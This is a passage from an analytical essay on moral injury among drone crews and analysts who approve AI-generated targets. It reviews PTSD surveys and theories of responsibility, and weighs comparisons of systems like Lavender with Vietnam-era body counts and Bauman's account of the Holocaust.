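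Drone crew who were not pilots did worse. Sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators were 32 percent more likely than other airmen to be diagnosed with PTSD, although their overall rate of mental health problems was about average. Their work resembles an analyst's more than a pilot's work does, so comparisons limited to pilots probably leave out the most relevant people.

Psychologists led by Wayne Chappelle surveyed drone crews for the Air Force in 2010 and again in 2012. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares the two surveys. The researchers used a 45-question measure of general distress and a 17-question PTSD checklist.

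| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| High distress | About 20% | 10.7% |
| High PTSD symptoms | 5% | 1.6% |
| Two years or less at their station | 36% | 58% |
| On swing or night shifts | 43% | 82% |

In 2010 the rate of high PTSD symptoms was above the 2 percent among noncombatant airmen at the same base, but well below the 12 to 17 percent other researchers had found in soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

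The apparent improvement in the crews' mental health between the surveys may reflect changes in who answered and how they were surveyed. Many more respondents were fairly new to their station in 2012, so they may have seen fewer strikes. Nearly half were pilots, up from about a third. The researchers had also switched from handing out paper forms in person to an anonymous web survey. Chappelle's group later found that just over 6 percent met the symptom criteria for PTSD.

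In both surveys, crews mostly blamed their stress on staff shortages, shift work and long hours. People in a targeting cell could easily be unhappy for the same reasons, whether or not they use AI.

Published figures vary widely. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a recent review, puts PTSD among drone operators at or above the level of some combat troops, and cites a rate of 8.2 percent within two years among Army operators. Chappelle's results do not support the comparison with combat troops as a general claim. Very little research existed when the story first became popular in the press. *Stress among UAV operators* (2014) reports that a search of the main psychology database found only one published experiment.

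There is less research on analysts who watch the video without flying the aircraft. In the New York Times Magazine in 2018, the journalist Eyal Press described a survey by Chappelle and others of 141 intelligence analysts and officers involved in remote combat. Three-quarters reported grief, remorse or sadness over killing, and many had such feelings for a month or more. A month of remorse after helping to kill someone is not necessarily an injury. Still, three-quarters is far more than the 1.6 percent with high PTSD symptoms, probably mainly because the researchers asked different questions.

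### Why PTSD rates are a poor measure

Chappelle's PTSD checklist followed the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which required a person to have responded to the trauma with fear, helplessness or horror for a PTSD diagnosis. Respondents scored each of 17 symptoms from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a total of 50 or more as high.

Suppose an analyst has learned that she approved a strike on a family. She cannot sleep or concentrate, has lost interest in everything and feels cut off from her friends. On the checklist, she gives each of these four symptoms the maximum score. She has no flashbacks and isn't jumpy, so she gives the other 13 symptoms a 1 each. Her total is 33, well below the cutoff, and the checklist has no item about guilt.

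Medical records also miss people because pilots have good reason to avoid doctors. An American pilot with a mental health diagnosis loses permission to fly until treatment succeeds and the Air Force grants a waiver, and can then wait another three months to a year. Pilots pass stricter health checks before they start, so a low rate of illness may partly reflect who gets the job.

*Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (Woolley, 2025), a thesis by a Royal Air Force officer, describes a 2017 review of British drone crews' health by senior medical officers. Clinical records showed no more mental illness than in the rest of the armed forces, but crews and their families reported more drinking, tiredness and emotional instability just before and after strikes. In 2020 an independent expert group again found no increase in diagnosed illness, but it thought the work probably breached "normal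 ethical standards" and could cause moral injury.

PTSD rates can also overstate moral injury. Sensor operators sometimes have to zoom in on bodies to confirm a strike's result. An operator who believes the strike was right could still have nightmares about the bodies, so the higher PTSD rate among these crews doesn't necessarily mean they feel guilty.

### How the manuals and newer scales treat moral problems

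The diagnostic criteria for PTSD have included persistent guilt or shame and distorted blame of oneself or others since 2013, so Woolley goes too far in writing that the current manual's definition has no moral component. Repeatedly seeing disturbing images at work also counts as traumatic exposure, so a drone analyst can qualify without having been in danger. But guilt alone is not enough for a diagnosis, and she would still need other symptoms, such as intrusive memories and avoidance.

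In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association broadened the category "religious or spiritual problem" to include moral problems. The category is on a list of problems that may need a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders. Moral injury is still not a diagnosis, but a clinician can now record an analyst's moral crisis without diagnosing a mental disorder.

Moral injury has been difficult to measure, partly because early researchers often confused the injury with the event that can cause it. *Mapping moral injury*, which introduces a new clinical interview for military patients, separates the two. If an analyst approved a mistaken strike, the approval would be the event, and any lasting change in how she sees herself and other people would be the injury.

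Estimates differ widely depending on whether they count exposure to a potentially injurious event or moral injury itself. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* describes a survey of 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3 percent reported such an event. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* reports that 504 Swedish veterans, or 26 percent of those studied, had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment. Only eight scored above the cutoff for moral injury, which is 1.6 percent of the 504 and about 0.4 percent of everyone in the study.

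The Swedish figure may be too low for people who approve strikes. In many of the situations the veterans described, they had not killed anyone but had been unable to help, such as when they had to leave a wounded civilian behind.

Woolley gives a much higher estimate, suggesting that 40 to 60 percent of serving personnel could be morally injured. She cites research on 90 US Marines in which moral injury was up to five times as common as PTSD, and multiplies Australian PTSD rates of 8 to 12 percent by five. A ratio from 90 Marines is not enough to support that estimate. The British figure that she treats as similar to Australia's also seems to cover all mental illness rather than PTSD alone. And applying the same ratio to Chappelle's 1.6 percent gives about 8 percent for drone crews, far below her estimate for serving personnel in general, even though drone crews are the people she is most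 worried about.

Her thesis is more convincing on the scales used to measure moral injury. She explains that one early scale was not sensitive enough to diagnose an individual, and that another did not link symptoms to a particular event. Litz and others published a better one in 2022, the Moral Injury Outcome Scale. Respondents report what happened, then answer questions about shame and lost trust. Researchers paired it with a measure of how much the person's daily life has suffered. The scale could already be used in a targeting cell, but there seem to be no published results from one.

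Moral injury can still be serious when it does occur. Williamson, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 204 volunteers for *The impact of moral injury on the wellbeing of UK military veterans* (2021). By Woolley's account, those with morally injurious experiences were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD or depression, and to have suicidal thoughts.

### Are people who use AI different from drone crews?

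Alexander, a US Navy officer who reviewed the subject in 2025, wrote that drone crews were still the only source of data on moral distress from such technology. In September 2026 Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, said it was still an open question whether AI increases moral injury. Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, quotes him as saying the military needs more research.

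Israeli intelligence staff have used AI targeting on a large scale since October 2023, but no published study seems to have measured moral injury among them. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* examines stress among Israeli drone operators, but it predates the Gaza war.

The only remaining evidence is a few remarks to journalists, and it is mixed. B., who used Lavender, said the machine made killing easier. Another officer, who had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system, only later came to see this as a serious decision. Neither man took a psychological test, and officers who agree to interviews may well be more troubled than their colleagues.

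Drone research may also be a poor guide to targeting cells, because the two jobs expose people to different things. Kirkpatrick describes a "paradox of distance". A drone operator might watch a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening, then take part in killing him. An analyst who reviews a name and a score sees none of that daily life. If the harm comes from watching people closely, targeting software could spare its users much of it.

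People can suffer without seeing their victims. A history of American bomber crews in the Second World War, published in a 2023 special issue of the US Air Force journal *Æther*, finds clear evidence of psychological trauma akin to moral injury, despite the crews' distance from the people they bombed. Targeting analysts may also have less control than drone crews, who can at least look at the target for hours.

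### Four predictions about the same analyst

Suppose software gives a man a high score, partly because his phone once belonged to a militant. An analyst has six minutes to review his file. She approves it, and a strike kills him. Three months later she learns that he was a taxi driver who had bought the phone second-hand.

Some writers predict that AI will make killing easier to live with. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, wrote that if such weapons bore the burden of killing, "fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury". Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and consider it an ethical duty to use such weapons in place of soldiers, because they would reduce war trauma. On this view, when a system picks the wrong man, the analyst is upset for a while but sees the death as the system's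 mistake, and recovers faster than someone who picked the target by hand.

This has some support. A faulty score is the kind of outside circumstance that Litz and colleagues say makes an act easier to come to terms with. AI advice also weakened the Belgian officers' and cadets' sense of responsibility, but only slightly. However, both Scharre and Cappuccio's group were writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas our analyst approved this target herself.

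Scharre's claim is about the total number of people who suffer, which could fall even as the risk to each person rises. If 2,000 people handle 1,000 targets, with one approver per target, and 50 are wrongly approved, at most 50 people have a mistaken approval on their conscience. If 20 people with AI handle the same targets and make the same number of mistakes, each makes 2.5 on average. At most 20 people can then be morally injured instead of 50, but nearly all 20 have a mistake to regret. Scharre does not want machines to take over all of this, and wrote that "someone should bear the moral burden of war."

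Alexander quotes Edward Tick, a psychotherapist who has worked with veterans, as saying that troops who kill from far away often feel detached from what they have done. Tick thinks they may not see the enemy as human or come to terms with their past until long after they leave the military, if ever. The analyst might shrug when she hears about the taxi driver, then get into a taxi ten years later and be unable to stop thinking about him. Some ethicists would say the shrug was already a moral injury, because her work had dulled her conscience.

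The officer who added 1,200 names fits this pattern, though his change of heart took months rather than decades. The theory is hard to disprove, because whenever a former analyst seems fine, someone can say that she will feel guilty later. Testing it requires setting a date by which the guilt should appear.

Kirkpatrick thinks injury could come from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". The analyst's name is on the approval, but she could not have found out about the phone in six minutes, and her commander set the pace. She may feel angry and betrayed as well as guilty, which is close to Shay's version of moral injury. Galliott, who co-wrote the case for relief, has also suggested that systems could injure operators by limiting their ability to oversee lethal action. On this account, an analyst with an hour, good evidence and the freedom to say no should be at less risk of moral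 injury than one with a quota, whether or not either of them uses AI.

Kirkpatrick's prediction seems the most plausible of the four, although the evidence for it is indirect. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* draws on a survey of 2,941 people. Among stressful experiences on deployment, the two strongest predictors of moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation. The analyst's situation partly resembles both, but the Canadians were on deployment, often in danger, and the deaths they felt responsible for were those of allies.

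### Moral enmeshment and moral luck

Alexander expects people to feel responsible for what a machine does even when they have little control over it, and calls this "moral enmeshment". He starts from the French philosopher Bruno Latour's idea that a person and a tool combine into something new when the person uses the tool to pursue a goal. For example, a chimpanzee with a stick can reach a banana that it could not reach alone. A Marine cannot control a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for where it lands, and a company commander feels responsible for what a Marine does out of sight.

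He also cites research on bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and sometimes held funerals for them. Some asked for a damaged robot to be repaired so they would get the same one back.

This part of the argument is weak for targeting software. Those soldiers were fond of a machine that took risks for them, but affection is different from guilt, and people seem unlikely to grow attached to a database in the same way. The comparison with the commander is better, since people do feel guilty about the actions of subordinates they could not control.

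Alexander's best argument comes from moral luck, the idea that we judge people partly for things outside their control. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong for anyone to resent him, but we would find it odd if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander also cites David Sussman, who thinks the driver should resist our attempts to let him off, even though we are right to make them.

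Two analysts might each spend six minutes on equally convincing files, one about a man who turns out to be a militant and the other about the taxi driver. Although they behaved identically, the idea of moral luck predicts that the second analyst will feel much worse. If so, telling her that she followed the procedure may not help much, because she already knows that.

The analogy is imperfect because the driver was taking only the ordinary risks of driving. An analyst who knows that one file in ten is wrong, and that she has no time to find out which, is more like a driver whose boss has ordered him to speed past a school. She may be partly to blame, in which case her guilt is not just bad luck. Her guilt is also easier to explain without Latour, because she pressed the button. Alexander was writing about autonomous weapons, where it is puzzling that an operator should feel guilty at all.

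It is also debatable whether the analyst's remorse is an injury. Williams thought that a driver who felt no remorse would be lacking something. Woolley similarly argues that if nobody in the RAF had moral injury, that could signal a serious problem in its culture. An ethicist writing in *Æther* objects to the word "injury" because it can suggest that the person is morally weak or damaged. A reasonable test is whether the analyst can still work, sleep and face her friends a year later.

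The four predictions differ most on timing and on what would make her feel worse.

| Prediction | Soon after she learns | Years later | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | Brief regret | Mostly recovered | Having chosen the target without software |
| Delay | Little feeling | Guilt | Distance from the victim |
| Lack of control | Guilt and anger | Depends on whether anyone admits fault | Short reviews, quotas and little freedom to reject |
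| Enmeshment | Guilt, as if the choice were all hers | Persistent guilt | A close partnership with the machine, and a bad outcome |

More than one of them could be right, because an analyst might feel relief while her unit is winning and guilt when she leaves the service.

### What study could tell them apart?

A survey comparing AI users with other analysts would not be enough to show that AI makes moral injury more likely, because cells that adopt AI tend to speed up at the same time. If their staff were worse off, the cause could be the software or the pace.

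Researchers would need cells with AI and cells without it, with both long and short reviews in each group. Nobody should shorten reviews of real targets for an experiment, but militaries introduce software unit by unit and already work at different speeds, so researchers could compare existing units. They would record how long each analyst had per file and how often she could reject one without trouble. They would give everyone the Moral Injury Outcome Scale before the software arrived and again after one month, one year and five years.

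If the relief theory is right, AI users who learn of a mistake will have lower scores than other analysts throughout. If Tick is right, their scores will start low and climb. If Kirkpatrick is right, the length of the reviews will affect scores more than the software does. If enmeshment occurs, AI users will have high scores even where the machine did most of the work. Researchers could test for moral luck by comparing analysts who were equally careful in their reviews but whose strikes turned out differently.

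Researchers would struggle to find enough people to test whether AI makes moral injury more likely. If 10 percent of ordinary analysts and 15 percent of AI users developed moral injury, a study would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The American cell that uses Maven has around 20 people, and Israel's target centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war. Comparing average scores instead of counting people above a cutoff would reduce the number needed, but several militaries would probably still have to pool their data, and they would have to let outsiders near classified work.

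The analysts would also have to find out whom they had killed, but the Israeli army often stopped checking. Telling analysts about their mistakes may hurt them, but without that feedback they cannot learn to catch the next one. A military that hides the results to spare its analysts' feelings would do so at the expense of civilians.

### What militaries do for their staff

In early September 2026, some chaplains in US Army Europe and Africa attended a conference on the moral and spiritual effects of AI. Campbell reports that they discussed the dissociation that can come with flying first-person-view drones, and automated systems that leave troops less time to think about the moral consequences of their actions. The event was small, and experts told Campbell that such efforts would have to grow a great deal.

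Drone crews already have more help than that. The US Air Force placed psychologists, physiologists and chaplains with its Reaper squadrons and gave them security clearances. The clearances are essential because an analyst cannot describe a classified strike to an uncleared chaplain, even though conversations with military chaplains are normally confidential. She cannot tell her family either. The RAF appointed a wellbeing supervisor for its crews in 2017 and uses a programme in which trained colleagues talk to people after a traumatic event. Woolley thinks this is not enough, and she found no data on whether the American teams work.

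JoAnne Bass, then the most senior enlisted member of the US Air Force, wrote in *Æther* in 2023 that the service as an institution had only recently begun to address moral injury.

The Pentagon has changed what it wants from chaplains. In December 2025 Hegseth promised to "make the Chaplain Corps great again" by returning it to religious ministry (Sampson, *Hegseth orders overhaul of Chaplain Corps*, 2025). He also scrapped the Army's guide to spiritual fitness (Task & Purpose, *A field competition for Army chaplains tests spiritual mettle*). In October 2026 the Pentagon opened an Office of Religious Affairs that answers directly to him and is meant to reverse what he calls a loss of religious community (Stassis, *Pentagon launches Office of Religious Affairs, will report directly to Hegseth*, 2026). Critics think religious nationalism is reshaping a service that exists for troops of every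 faith (for example, Inkstick, *From Pulpit to Pipeline*, 2026).

A religious analyst might welcome a chaplain who talks about sin and forgiveness, which are old ways of dealing with guilt. An analyst with no religion, like many young troops, may be less inclined to see one. It is too early to know which effect will be larger. An essay from the group AI and Faith cites research that units with their own chaplains have significantly lower rates of moral injury. That would be encouraging, but the difference could have other causes, such as better leaders in those units.

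Therapists find justified guilt particularly hard to treat. Treatment for PTSD often helps patients see that they are blaming themselves unfairly, which works for a soldier who could not have saved a friend. But an analyst who skipped a check because she was tired has reason to blame herself, and she may not trust anyone who tells her otherwise. Litz and colleagues proposed that such patients imagine talking to someone whose moral judgement they respect, and look for ways to make amends. Antidepressants can relieve the low mood but, as Woolley notes, they do not resolve the moral problem.

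Chaplains could also try to prevent the injury. National Catholic Reporter's *Navy chaplain spiritual care must be core military planning* argues for putting them in planning rooms, where they can ask whether something is right while others discuss whether it is possible. In a targeting cell, a chaplain might ask why analysts have only six minutes per file. If Kirkpatrick is right about control, a commander who then doubled the time would help the analysts more than counselling afterwards would.

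## Is industrialised killing a fair comparison?

Some of the Israelis who had too little time for each target compared their work to a factory. Critics of AI targeting often go further and link it to an older literature, much of it about the Holocaust, on how ordinary organisations come to kill large numbers of people. The comparison captures fairly well how targeting cells divide and measure their work, but it is a poor match for the purpose of the killing, and the Vietnam War is a much closer precedent than the death camps.

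### What the insiders meant by "factory"

In November 2023, +972 Magazine quoted a former intelligence officer who used the phrase "mass assassination factory" to describe the Gospel and complained that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". Another source, who had worked in the army's targeting division, said "It really is like a factory", referring to the checklists, the speed and the superiors who counted targets. That complaint is about how people worked, and someone could make it even if every target were lawful.

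The phrase "AI factory" comes from someone else, a former military leader who told the Washington Post in December 2024, "This was an AI factory. The man was replaced by the machine." In the version the NZ Herald reprinted, the remark follows criticism of Unit 8200 for making it hard for analysts to warn senior commanders before the Hamas attack. The speaker was apparently complaining about a different problem, the unit's failure to protect Israelis.

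Commanders themselves used the term "AI factories", presumably as praise, for the divisions that built targeting algorithms. Most readers will have met the term in the original headline, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), where it sounds like a comment on the bombing.

### Bauman and Kelman on how organisations weaken conscience

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argues that the genocide depended on ordinary office skills such as planning, budgeting and dividing up work, and was not a relapse into barbarism. He quotes the historian Henry Feingold, who called Auschwitz "a mundane extension of the modern factory system". He also cites an estimate that no more than 10 percent of SS men were abnormal by clinical standards. SS leaders tried to keep zealots out of the killing units because they trusted discipline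 more than enthusiasm.

In Bauman's account, a large organisation splits a task into small parts, and each person answers to a superior for doing one part well. This technical responsibility gradually replaces moral responsibility, or concern for what happens to the people affected. A railway clerk who gets a train to its destination on time has met the technical responsibility, whoever is on board. Superiors encourage this by promising to answer for the result. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded a mobile killing unit, told the Nuremberg court that he had surrendered his conscience because he was a soldier and therefore "a cog".

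Bauman also thought that people feel less responsible the further they are from the results. He drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. With the victim in another room, 65 percent continued to the maximum shock. When volunteers had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, 30 percent continued to the maximum. In another version, volunteers did a secondary task while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 out of 40 carried on to the end.

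That last version is the closest to an analyst's job. Although distance from the victim increased obedience, distance from the person giving orders reduced it. Only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed fully when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. An analyst usually works near her commanders and far from the people she helps to target, which these results suggest is the combination most likely to produce obedience. Many of Milgram's volunteers later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

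One of Bauman's less famous examples may be the most useful for understanding target production. In 1942, after the deportations and mass murder had begun, Nazi officials responsible for Jewish policy were still issuing decrees that banned German Jews from keeping pets. Nobody had to order this, because the officials still had their jobs and kept issuing decrees. A targeting division with hundreds of staff could similarly keep producing targets after it has run out of valuable ones.

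In a 1973 essay on massacres such as the one at My Lai in Vietnam, the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified three conditions that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. He thought hatred of the victims, often racial, was an important part of mass killing but not its main trigger.

Kelman's first condition is authorisation. When a legitimate authority orders violence, encourages it or quietly lets it happen, people feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Israeli order that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike is a plausible example.

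Routinisation, the second, reduces the number of decisions, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether the work is right. It also keeps their attention on details. For example, an analyst with a checklist may worry about whether she has filled in every field.

The third is dehumanisation, in which people stop seeing the victims as human beings to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought the perpetrators were dehumanised too, in that they stop acting on their own values and feel pushed along by outside forces. B., the officer who said he had "zero added value as a human" when he approved Lavender's targets, described something similar.

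### Anders, Eatherly and guilt too large to imagine

On 6 August 1945, Claude Eatherly flew the plane that checked the weather over Hiroshima about an hour before another crew dropped the bomb. The flight required much the same technical work as his earlier ones, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026), but it helped kill 70,000 people. He later attempted suicide several times and became a psychiatric patient. In June 1959 the German philosopher Günther Anders began writing to him, and their letters appeared in English as *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962).

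Anders told Eatherly that, because of technology, people can now be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine, and which they would reject if they could. He called such people "guiltlessly guilty". Part of the trouble is that nobody can feel 70,000 times worse about 70,000 deaths than about one.

Eatherly's doctors considered him ill, but the historian Taratko recounts that Anders thought his distress was a sign of moral health. Eatherly was at first a voluntary patient at a hospital in Waco, Texas, but was later held there against his will, partly because the authorities were uneasy about the attention he was getting.

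The Spectator (1962) said Anders's kind of philosophy was more at home "in pulpits than in schools of logic". The journalist William Bradford Huie later argued that Eatherly and his admirers had exaggerated both his remorse and his role in the bombing. Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that dropped the bomb, said he never lost any sleep over it. Eatherly's case is therefore weak evidence that people with small parts in a large killing usually feel guilty, although some drone crews have described similar guilt.

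Anders's idea also fits atomic bombing better than it fits a targeting cell. An analyst handles one name or building at a time, and often has an estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill. She could imagine those deaths if she had time. Her situation is closer to Eatherly's when she handles dozens of files a day, or thinks of each man as one of tens of thousands on a list.

### Sensors and body counts in Vietnam

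In Operation Igloo White, which ran from the late 1960s until 1973, American aircraft dropped thousands of sound and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Relay planes passed the sensors' signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers helped staff work out where a convoy was heading. Controllers then sent coordinates to aircraft, whose onboard computers could release the bombs automatically. The historian Paul Edwards writes in *The Closed World* (1996) that the bombs usually exploded within five minutes of the signal appearing on a screen.

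General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, was delighted by such technology. In 1969 he predicted that on future battlefields, data links and computers would let armies locate, track and target the enemy "almost instantaneously". In 2026 Admiral Cooper described AI in similar terms, as a way to turn hours or days of work into seconds.

Igloo White was much less successful than its operators believed. A 1971 Senate staff report pointed out that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in one year than the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. According to Edwards, the North Vietnamese had learned to fool the sensors with recordings of truck noise, and many of the bombs fell on empty jungle. The system located signals quickly and precisely but was much worse at identifying what had caused them. Lavender has the same weakness when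 it works from a phone that a militant gave to his brother, but the resulting strike hits a family rather than empty jungle.

Body counts in the Vietnam War are the better precedent for quotas. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary and a former Ford executive, tried to manage the war through statistics, mainly the number of enemy dead. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), quote an American medic who called this "a real incentivizing of death". It gave soldiers a reason to kill people who might be enemies and to count them as enemies afterwards. Soldiers often treated anyone in the loose clothes Americans called "black pajamas" as a suspect.

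In Operation Speedy Express, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in six months but captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported deaths. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians.

An anonymous "Concerned Sergeant" in the division had already written to Westmoreland in 1970 that pressure for a high body count was getting civilians killed. Even if he was only 10 percent right, he wrote, the deaths amounted to a My Lai every month for over a year. The journalist Nick Turse found the letters in an archive decades later.

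Israeli officers described numerical goals for targets rather than bodies. A body count rewards soldiers for killing and for counting the dead as enemies, whereas a target quota rewards analysts for loosening the definition of a target, even if no strike follows. The military can also meet its quota without learning whom it killed. In Vietnam, commanders could at least compare the body count with the number of weapons captured, which might have made them suspicious. The Israeli army often had no comparable check for junior militants, because it had stopped listening for news of who had died.

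### Renic and Schwarz on "cold" violence

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, apply this tradition to autonomous weapons. They agree with supporters of such weapons that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, fear or hatred, and that machines feel none of these, but they argue that many of the worst episodes of modern killing were cold and systematic. Autonomous weapons could make atrocities driven by emotion less common but systematic ones more likely.

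They worry about "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and efficiency come to dominate the act of killing, but they do not object to all organised warfare or to the laws of war, which are themselves a system of rules. They think intensified systematization harms two groups of people.

The first group is the targets, whom the system treats as members of a category. In the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, British troops swept the countryside in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Nazi camps sorted prisoners with coloured triangles. An autonomous weapon would classify a person from patterns in data that may have little to do with what that person has done or intends, and the person could not correct the classification.

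The second group is the people who run the system. Here the argument follows Kelman but adds that the machine becomes an authority. Users rarely understand how it reached a result, so they defer to it. The experiments on automation bias give this some support. But the American cadets changed their answers as readily for a human adviser as for a robot, which suggests that a machine may have no more authority than a human adviser.

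Renic and Schwarz's account of routinisation is more persuasive. War always involves doubtful cases, and the doubt gives someone a reason to stop and think. If software turns a doubtful case into a score above a threshold, it hides the doubt without resolving it.

The best recent precedent for the comparison is probably the American drone programme. Officials at first said it was for confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standard slipped as the killing became routine. President Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to remind people it was not target practice. Targeting with Lavender in Gaza similarly moved from senior commanders to junior members, but within weeks.

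*Crimes of Dispassion* is about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Schwarz has extended the argument to Lavender and the Gospel in the magazine Tank, writing that they are not autonomous weapons but still marginalise human agency in favour of speed and scale. This extension needs evidence that the people who approve strikes have stopped using their own judgement, and how much they used it varied between Israeli units. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's conditions to explain the risks of moral deskilling, but it too is mainly about autonomous weapons.

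### Replies to the argument

In a 2023 article criticising opponents of autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that such weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and only carry out rules that people have programmed. On this view, a cruel result is the fault of whoever wrote the rules. Renic and Schwarz argue instead that developers also train AI systems on data, so nobody wrote the rule that picked out a particular man. They add that frequent updates make it hard to know whether the version in use is the one that passed its tests. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) replies directly to Heller's article.

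Heller is partly right about decision support. People chose to train Lavender on a broad definition of Hamas and set its threshold, but no one decided that a particular civil defence worker should score above that threshold.

Others doubt that being killed by a machine is morally different for the victim, since a missile does the same damage whoever selected the target. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether the usual objections to autonomous weapons would apply equally to any long-distance weapon. A man at home cannot plead with a bomber pilot any more than he can with a robot. They think one objection still holds against autonomous weapons, because soldiers on both sides accept that other human beings may target them but have never granted that right to machines, which cannot understand the value of a life.

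This objection would not apply to a targeting cell in which an officer really decides, but it would apply more strongly as the officer's approval became a formality. It also does little to help civilians, who never agreed to let anyone target them.

### Comparing the cases feature by feature

| Feature | The Holocaust | The Vietnam War | AI-enabled targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Clerks, railway staff and guards each did one part | Sensor staff sent coordinates to pilots | Analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots each handle a step |
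| Numerical goals | Production-style management in the camps | Body counts | Daily target numbers in parts of the Israeli military |
| Distance | Remote offices, but also shootings at close range | Remote bombing and infantry combat | Mostly screens and files |
| Category | Ancestry | Often clothing or location | Contacts, behaviour, phone data or old database labels |
| Intent | To kill every member of a people | To defeat an enemy force | To defeat an enemy force, with some civilian deaths accepted in advance |
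| Legal review | Punished some unauthorised killing | Rules that pressure for bodies undermined | Lawyers check targets, with disputed rigour |

The resemblance is strongest in the first two rows. It is weaker on distance, which does not fully explain even the Holocaust. In July 1942 a battalion of German reserve policemen shot about 1,500 Jews at close range near the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander had offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and the historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at that point. Neither distance nor the threat of punishment explains what the rest did. In their *Editors' introduction* to a later volume on Bauman, Palmer and Brzeziński describe an effort to reassess his book in light of newer historical research.

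Evidence from the Vietnam War supports the same doubt. Gault, who served for two years as an Army psychiatrist, found that many of the relatively normal young men he interviewed had seen or joined in the slaughter of defenceless Vietnamese. One of his explanations, "the dilution of responsibility", fits Bauman's account, but two others, the influence of psychopaths in the group and the easy availability of firepower, have little to do with bureaucracy or computers.

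The Nazis, American forces in Vietnam and Israel's Lavender system all sorted people into categories, but the categories differ. A Jew under Nazi rule could do nothing to leave the category. Lavender's score depends partly on behaviour, and its purpose was to separate militants from everyone else. A system that did this well enough would protect civilians. The resemblance is stronger where human review was minimal. In units that only confirmed that a flagged person was male, the human check was about as crude as treating black pyjamas as a sign of the Viet Cong.

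The comparison with the Holocaust fails on intent. The Nazi state killed Jews in order to eliminate them as a people. A source told +972 Magazine that when a three-year-old girl dies in a strike on a home in Gaza, someone in the army has decided that her death was "a price worth paying" to hit another target. That decision may be terrible and unlawful, but the girl's death is not the purpose of the strike, and an army that achieved its aim some other way would have no reason to kill her.

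The strikes on high-rises are harder to defend in these terms, since sources said their real purpose was to harm civilian society. But the people who had planned such strikes in earlier wars assumed residents would have left and nobody would die. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, and Israel denies the accusation. If the judges found genocidal intent, the difference in purpose would be much smaller. They would have to look for that intent mainly in orders and statements, because a list of suspected militants fits either side's account.

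Legal review is another large difference. Five people told the Washington Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered Israel's target bank. The SS also had rules, and Bauman notes that men who killed for pleasure could in principle face trial. But those rules covered only whether a killing was authorised, not whether the victim should live. A lawyer who applies the law of war can save lives by finding that a proposed target is a school.

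Legal review can also serve as authorisation in Kelman's sense, if analysts stop asking questions because a lawyer has approved the strike. A lawyer who checks individual strikes against a limit of 20 civilian deaths may have no say in setting that limit.

Bauman thought that the rules of bureaucracy contain nothing that would prevent genocide, but not that bureaucracy must lead to it. His argument is often used to support stronger claims. Menschenfreund (2010), in *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity*, complains that radical thinkers are too eager to portray the Holocaust as a by-product of Western rationality. Likewise, a targeting cell's goal of 100 targets a day contains no reason to spare anybody, so restraint has to come from the law, the commander or the analyst.

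### Bureaucracy came before AI, and could be worse without it

Armies kept target lists and divided up the work long before they had AI. In the 2014 Gaza war, before Israel used the Gospel, 606 people died in strikes on family homes, about a quarter of all civilian deaths. In an eight-day campaign in 2012, Israel hit about 1,500 targets, nearly 190 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, it averaged a little over twice that.

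These figures suggest that AI did more to sustain the pace than to create it. A shortage of worthwhile targets used to limit the pace, and software weakened that limit by refilling the target bank, though AI is not to blame for the whole system.

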